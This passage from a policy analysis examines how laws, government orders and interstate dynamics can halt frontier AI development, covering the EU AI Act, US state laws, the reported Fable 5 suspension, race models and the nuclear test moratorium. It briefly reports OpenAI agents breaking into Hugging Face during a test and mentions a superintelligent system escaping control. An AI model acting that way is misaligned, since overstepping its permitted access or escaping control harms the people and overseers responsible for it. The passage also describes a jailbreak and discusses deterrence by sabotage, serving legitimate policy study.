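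The comparison with the biologists' halts is weakest on money. Genentech's backers had invested only $100,000 by mid-1976, whereas Anthropic is valued at $1.5 trillion. Yet within a year, the prospect of cloning insulin was already putting pressure on the rules.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows that companies can exercise restraint even when large sums are at stake. An idle reactor loses its owner a lot of money, but for most of INPO's early history, American electricity companies were local monopolies whose customers could not switch to a competitor. They could share safety knowledge or close a plant for repairs without losing customers to a rival. An AI developer that did the same might lose its customers and its lead.

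## When do laws and government orders stop an AI system?

Governments have used laws on privacy, communications or exports to stop people from using particular AI products, often within a day. In Italy, Malaysia and the United States, the products were available again within a month, after the companies promised new safeguards. None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China lets an agency stop the training of a model it considers unsafe, the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor.

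### What the laws can compel

Of these laws, the EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest power to stop an AI system. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has let the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

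The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. Before it requests a recall, it can also open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, so a developer can avoid a halt by adopting safety measures.

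The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Commission probably could not enforce this promise before a model reaches the market.

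California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires AI developers to disclose information. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

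California can enforce a halt only where a company has written one into its own framework. Even then, breaking the promise could be cheaper than keeping it, because a two-week halt could cost a developer tens of millions of dollars in idle chips alone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows the Californian law but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* classes both laws and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. Anthropic supported all three, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* framework argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

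In China, a developer needs government approval before it offers a chatbot to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The assessment focuses on the model's output, including on political subjects, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without this approval.

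| Law | What it mainly compels | Can officials stop a release? | Can officials stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Yes | No general power |
| California, SB 53 | Publication, incident reports | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publication, incident reports | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315, as Amodei describes it | Publication, incident reports | No | No |
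| China's generative AI rules | Assessment and registration before public launch | Yes | No general power |

Regulators have come closest to stopping training through privacy and consumer law. In June 2024, Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to. Meta went ahead about a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. The same regulator took X to court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop using a set of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which made the photo app Ever, delete facial recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. These actions stopped companies from using particular data, but Meta and X could still train models of the same size on other data.

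### The halting powers that lawmakers gave up

California nearly adopted a law that applied to the training of AI models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to describe the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown.

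This requirement was a safety measure because it made developers able to halt but gave no official the power to order a halt. A separate clause came closer to a compulsory halt by banning developers from releasing a model, or using it for most purposes, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have gone to court over a violation that threatened public safety, before any disaster occurred.

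OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model would operate in a high-risk setting. Both objections concerned which models the bill covered, so a bill with wider coverage could have kept the shutdown requirement. But SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, contained neither that requirement nor the earlier bill's ban on unreasonable risk.

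New York removed a similar ban from its law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments, adopted in early 2026, replaced most of the text, including the ban, with provisions modelled on SB 53. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

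"Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, and a developer would have been the first to judge whether its model posed such a risk, but a court could have overruled the developer. Under the laws that passed, a company can release a model if its framework permits it, however dangerous the state thinks the release is.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced a frontier model off the market without using any AI law. Fable 5 was then Anthropic's most capable public model. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, available only to a limited group.

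Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence before it could let any foreign national use either model. This included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs an export licence.

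According to HEAL Security, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about technology that could reach foreign military intelligence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of a copy of the letter. It reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

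The order restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying this was necessary to ensure compliance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic did not attempt to separate customers by nationality. The company kept selling its older models. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, who lost access, but it did not forbid American staff to use the two models or train new ones.

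The government's reasons are known mainly from Anthropic and the press. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence. The technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

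Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks. Austin Globe's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials himself. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells its own models, so its motives are unclear.

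Anthropic replied that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Narrower jailbreaks affect every company's models, and Anthropic argued that a standard of recalling every model that has one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic was judging the seriousness of a flaw in its own product, so its account of the demonstration needs caution. Its argument about the standard is stronger, because it would hold even if the flaw were somewhat worse than Anthropic believed.

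### What Anthropic gave in return

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as lifting the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could name everyone who would have it.

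Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of the technology reaching the wrong hands. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. News Anyway reports that Fable 5 returned to all of Anthropic's main products, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted American organisations. The order probably did not cause that restriction, since the government no longer required a licence for either model and Anthropic had restricted Mythos before the order.

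The letters are less specific than the press about what Anthropic conceded. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details. According to DW, which cites the June 30 letter as seen by Reuters, Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic added more safeguards.

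A promise to look for security risks adds little, because Anthropic said that by 12 June it was already monitoring for jailbreaks and keeping customer data for 30 days to help investigate them. The commitment on releases could matter more if it gives officials a say in when future models go on sale, but it is unclear from the quoted wording whether it does.

### ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in Malaysia

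On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT the next day. The authority said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people.

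Two weeks later, the authority published a list of what OpenAI had to do by the end of April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a step asking users to confirm their age. The order was not meant to make the model less capable of causing harm, and these changes did not do so.

Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January 2026, after people had used it to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. The country's communications regulator had sent two notices earlier that month and considered the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. It restored access on 23 January, after X confirmed new safeguards. Indonesia had blocked Grok a day before Malaysia did, and regulators elsewhere were investigating, so the safeguards cannot be attributed to Malaysia's block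 alone.

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Grok in Malaysia | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None in public | Two notices | None |
| Time from order to shutdown | About a day | Immediate | The same evening |
| Legal basis | Data protection law | Communications law | Export controls |
| Evidence | Published list of legal faults | Images that anyone could find | No reasons in the letter, a verbal account of one jailbreak |
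| What the company offered | Privacy notice, objection form, age step | New limits on image-making | Work on security risks, cooperation with officials |
| Length | Four weeks | 12 days | 19 days |

### Why the halts ended in bargains

A shutdown costs the company money every day, which gives it a reason to settle. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and a shutdown costs $10 million a day. If the company expects to stay offline for more than five days unless it adopts the safeguard, it will save money by agreeing at once. If officials instead wanted the company to give up its next model, agreeing might cost it billions, and it would save money by agreeing only if it expected the shutdown to last for months. This is one reason to expect that governments can use short shutdowns to get safeguards more easily than to get longer halts.

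The method works less well on a company with little business in the country. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block, and the two sides did not quickly reach an agreement. Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models and run them on their own machines.

The clarity of an order also affects what a government achieves with it. Italy gave OpenAI a list of changes to make, which let the public check whether the company had made them. When officials order a halt without giving reasons, the company has to guess what would satisfy them, and no one else can tell whether the danger has passed.

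Lawyers criticized the secrecy of the Fable 5 order. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls it "a secret letter issued without warning" and questions whether a company exports anything when a model replies to a foreigner's prompt. If not, the Commerce Department may have lacked the power to issue the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The 2018 law also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies.

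Anthropic complied and got its models back, which was quicker than a lawsuit. But no court ruled on the legal question, and the government can make the same threat again.

The order applied only to Anthropic, although the company claimed that a rival's model could do the same thing. The administration was in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The letters contain no sign that this dispute influenced the order, but without stated reasons, outsiders could not rule it out. Selective orders also give companies an incentive to report rivals' flaws to officials and to stay on good terms with those officials, neither of which necessarily makes models safer.

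The need for speed and some secrecy doesn't explain why Anthropic got no written reasons. Publishing the details of a working jailbreak would help attackers, and when the danger is real, a full hearing could take longer than an attack. But a government could give the company its reasons in private, submit them to a judge within days, and publish them once the company had fixed the flaw.

### Amodei's five principles

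In his June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and argued that governments should be able to block or reverse a release if outside testing revealed unacceptable risks. He limited this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. Anthropic complained that the Fable 5 order came without a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

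By November, he wanted officials to be able to stop training too. His second pacing essay gives five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) summarises them. Two of the principles would mainly produce information. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release, and publicly disclose serious incidents. They would also have to let embedded evaluators in.

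The other three principles could stop work. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model and audit its developer, including how well the developer protects the model's weights. If they found an unacceptable risk, officials could use a defined procedure to block the model's training, internal use or release.

Officials could also block a model without showing that it was an imminent danger. An agency would set capability thresholds, with safety and security standards for each, and a developer whose model reached a threshold without meeting the standards would have to stop. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, but preferred thresholds. Thresholds would turn the conditional halt commitments that companies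 once made into law, and the agency, rather than the company, would decide whether a developer had to stop.

His remaining principle is that developers be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models. The agency could extend the wait, and safety and security work would probably get narrow exemptions. Developers could keep training with help from older models in the meantime, so the rule would halt only one internal use of the new model. But it would limit how often a new model can speed up work on the next. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four such steps a year and a 60-day wait about six, compared with 26 under the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted.

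A developer could try to avoid the wait by producing a series of models, none "significantly" more capable than the one before. Comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait would prevent this.

Blocking training is harder than blocking a release, because an agency cannot test a model that does not exist yet. It would have to rely on forecasts and earlier models, or stop a run partway to test an unfinished copy. The agency will block harmless runs if it is too cautious, but if it waits for clear results, it may act only after the weights exist and somebody could steal them.

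Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state rules on frontier safety only on the specific points it covers. The bill that reaches Congress may differ from the essay. A draft that Anthropic had been promoting leaked in October. According to a Semafor report cited by UA.News, one of the company's lobbyists then promised revisions, including on whether federal rules would override state ones. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that lawmakers expect to take up AI regulation again when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

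### Objections to the plan

In August, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, attacked an earlier proposal for a body that would test models before release, comparing it to the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "slow us down horribly" and that China would win. Amodei's plan is meant to slow dangerous models, so delay is a fair objection only for models that turn out to be safe. A deadline for the agency could limit that delay. An executive order already lets companies volunteer a model for official review up to 30 days before release.

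Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to officials having the power to switch off AI at all. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning those officials. The Fable 5 order gives this worry some support, but it also shows that officials can already force a model offline with very little procedure. A statute that required evidence and allowed appeals could therefore restrain them more than current law does.

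Others suspect that Anthropic wants rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) includes the complaint that model legislation circulated by the company defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, 1% of the roughly 10^27 that current frontier models use. That threshold would be a tenth of the one in California's law. If the description is accurate, it contradicts Amodei's claim that his proposals fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies, though Congress could fix this by raising the threshold.

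The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consultancy, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An auditor paid that much by its client has a reason to avoid offending it, and Amodei's plan would be more convincing if the agency chose the auditors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the broader accusation. He argues, UA.News reports, that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people are wary of the companies.

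A legal wait would also be hard to police from outside. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express article on Amodei's September essay, points out that satellites can count missiles but can't distinguish a data centre training an AI model's successor from one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could see the difference, so enforcing the wait would depend on their having enough access.

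Hot Air also objects that the law would bind only American developers. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, scores 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills on exports and chip security for that purpose.

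## How do governments' incentives differ from companies'?

A government can order every developer in its country to stop at the same time, so none has to fear falling behind the others. But it cannot order foreign developers or their governments to stop. Governments also use AI in their armed forces and intelligence agencies, which gives them a reason to oppose some safety measures that a company would accept.

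### What each stands to gain and lose

| | Frontier developer | National government |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks | Revenue, a technical lead, skilled staff | Security, economic growth, staying in power |
| Could lose in a catastrophe | At most the value of the company | Citizens, territory, possibly the state itself |
| Plans for | The next few models and funding rounds | The next election, and decades of rivalry |
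| Answers to | Investors, customers, staff, courts, regulators | Voters or a ruling party, its legislature, its own courts |
| What others can do to it | Sue it, leave it, boycott it, fine it, refuse it a licence | Offer it treaties, inspect it, cut off its supplies, threaten it |

Governments have more reason than companies to fear a catastrophe. A company can lose no more than it is worth, but a government has to deal with all the harm in its country. If officials considered nothing else, they would want to halt work more often than companies do.

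A halt hurts the economy immediately, while the disaster it prevents might have happened under a later government. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so a long halt could shrink many voters' savings just before an election. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, but they too rely on economic growth for public support.

Most of the pressures that work on companies have little effect on states. Courts can overturn individual government decisions, but they cannot threaten a state with bankruptcy, and they have little power over foreign governments. A researcher who dislikes a company's conduct can join a rival, and a customer can switch products, but few citizens can change which government they live under. A state also doesn't need a licence from anyone to build AI.

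States influence one another through treaties, inspections, trade and threats. A treaty can require either a halt or a safety measure, but the other state has to agree to it and to any inspections. Export controls don't require a rival's consent and can slow its training by denying it chips, but they don't make its remaining training safer.

On 16 November 2026, the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent linked this to China's effort to build its own supply. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If they catch up, the United States will lose much of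 the leverage over China that these limits provide.

### Why a national halt moves the race abroad

In the worked example with two firms and a prize of 100, the firms together get 84 if both halt and 74 if both only add safeguards. Neither firm will halt alone, but a government could gain them the extra 10 by ordering both to stop.

Now suppose a foreign firm carries on. The country loses 1 for each percentage point of winning chance that moves abroad, so the order is worthwhile only if fewer than 10 points move. If each accident would also do 200 of harm to the public, the two halts prevent another 20 of expected harm, which raises the limit to 30 points. A government may therefore reasonably want a halt that its own firms would reject.

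Hostility between states makes a halt less likely. If the government dislikes a foreign victory as much as it values a domestic one, each lost point counts double, and the limit falls from 30 points to 15. The foreign government faces the same calculation, so each may keep its firms working even if both would prefer that everyone stopped.

### When a state that is behind will gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A state that deploys can choose a more capable version, which improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both states.

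When two states compete to develop AI, the weaker one waits if hostility is only moderate or if it could not win even by cutting corners on safety. The danger then rises if it catches up. If hostility is high and the weaker state is close behind, it gambles on an unsafe system. In that case, the danger falls if it catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

This result complicates the case for export controls. In this model, they could make the race safer if they leave China far behind, but could make China more reckless if it is only slightly behind a rival it fears. The American lead, which Amodei puts at a year or less in most cases, may be short enough to encourage China to gamble.

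Safety research can also backfire by making states willing to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back, as Gan found with labs. This is less likely between very hostile states, which may already be deploying the riskiest versions.

In the model, a state keeps learning while it waits, so waiting is more like delaying a release than halting research or training. This is the model's main weakness as a guide to halts. AI can also do harm before it is deployed, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

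### Should rivals know how strong each other is?

In *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that the answer to this question depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety sharply if they find they are level. Overall, sharing this information makes the race less risky than if each state knows only its own capability, except when the race is highly decisive. That exception fits the warning from Armstrong and colleagues, whose model is as decisive as possible because the team with the highest score always wins.

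But nobody knows how decisive a race for advanced AI would be, so it is unclear which case applies. States may also struggle to share useful information. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could exchange all their test results and still disagree about who was ahead.

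### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Many people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, argue that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and assume that states act rationally and understand the stakes. They conclude that, on these premises, racing would threaten the state that races.

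A rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was complete. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people directing it could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. Katzke and Futerman infer that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to race. This is the assurance game described earlier, which they call a trust dilemma.

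*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a trust dilemma is only one of four possible outcomes. Which one occurs depends partly on how bad each state thinks losing control of superintelligence would be. The paper assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and none from pausing.

A simplified model of two equal states shows when racing is better than pausing. For each state, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. Each wins half the time if they make the same choice, but a state that races while its rival pauses wins 90% of the time. Catastrophe follows 15% of wins by a racing state and none by a pausing one. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.765 − 0.135C, so racing is better until C reaches about 2. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.1 − 0.135C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so racing is better until C reaches about 22.

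With these illustrative odds, both states race if they consider a catastrophe less than twice as bad as a victory is good. If they consider it 2 to 22 times as bad, they face a trust dilemma, and above 22 times, each pauses whatever the other does. The paper's fourth outcome arises when one state is ahead. The leader may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the weaker state races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

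States can make a pause easier to sustain by making it less bad to lose. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits, the lower limit falls from about 2 to 1.1.

Verification is a harder problem for Katzke and Futerman. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which would make an agreement easier to check. But by 2026 the most capable models were commercial products, and companies trained them in data centres that also served ordinary customers, so an inspector would have to distinguish between uses of the same machines.

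### Restraint through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of restraint that does not depend on trust, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They expect states to disable any rival AI project that threatens their survival. States could begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to start such a project.

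The strongest objection to this kind of deterrence comes from *Against racing to AGI*, which argues that if developers protect their projects well enough against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable. Developers are already improving their security for other reasons. For example, the restricted computing clusters that Anthropic built to protect its model weights from theft would also hinder a foreign saboteur. A useful safety measure could therefore make deterrence more dangerous.

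Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States or China would attack another nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one state could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The threat of attack is therefore least believable early on, when there is the most time to stop the project.

### The Pentagon's case against two limits

In 2026, the US government tried to punish Anthropic for keeping a safety measure. According to the company's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

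On 4 March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two federal laws. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so it put more pressure on Anthropic than losing one customer would have.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them, finding that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her conclusion that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government.

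On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by its contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not a supply-chain risk under the law, ABC News reports.

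On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

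The Pentagon can fairly argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. It also needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. But it could have addressed both concerns by buying a different model, without restricting what its contractors used. If the ruling stands, AI companies that want defence business will have a reason to leave out limits on military use, even openly stated ones.

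### How governments answered the calls for a slowdown

Developers had been asking governments for help with a slowdown since June 2026, when Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Amodei's September essay also asked for eventual cooperation with China.

President Trump rejected the idea. Rendall and colleagues quote him declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. In November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The administration uses "SI", short for superintelligence, to mean AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to be careful".

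The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto Romero's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also supports tighter controls on the chips that China can buy. A slowdown that preserves the American lead requires China to give up more than the United States does.

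People disagree about whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. But Alibaba's plan does not show that the Chinese government has the same goal.

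The two governments' negotiators still discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. At their summit later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

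Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA reports that no written statement included it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

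BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety, but neither VOA nor The Straits Times mentions one. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue by the November deadline.

None of these reported agreements halts anything. The one on military decisions overlaps with Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare but seems narrower, because an armed drone could still select a target by itself during an operation that humans had started. The administration had punished a company for insisting on a stricter limit, but it accepted this one when a rival accepted it too.

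Some American politicians want to go further. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty. Public fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the pause. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the expected force. Fallout reached people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. By early 1958, more than 9,000 scientists had signed the chemist Linus Pauling's petition against testing.

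The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to start one. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn.

Meanwhile, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a worldwide network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year once negotiations on a permanent ban began on 31 October. The Americans and Soviets hurried through dozens of tests before that date, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in early November. None of the three countries then conducted a full nuclear test for almost 34 months.

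All three countries gave up relatively little at first because they had recent test results to study. They could also detect large explosions in the atmosphere from far away, so a country that broke the halt openly would have given its rivals a reason to resume testing. Secret work was harder to rule out because small underground explosions could look like earthquakes, and the negotiators never agreed on how many inspections to allow. American scientists also ran secret experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, which their government did not count as tests.

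Commitment weakened before the halt ended. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In the summer of 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to resume. The Soviet Union began testing on 1 September and within two months had set off the largest bomb ever tested. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test, but was not ready to begin a large series in the atmosphere until the following April. Monitoring could reveal a test, but it did not give the Americans enough warning to be as ready as the Soviets.

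In 1963, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The treaty worked more like a safety measure than a halt. It removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public while letting the arms race continue, and the United States conducted more tests after signing than before.

### Do states prefer safeguards for the same reason companies do?

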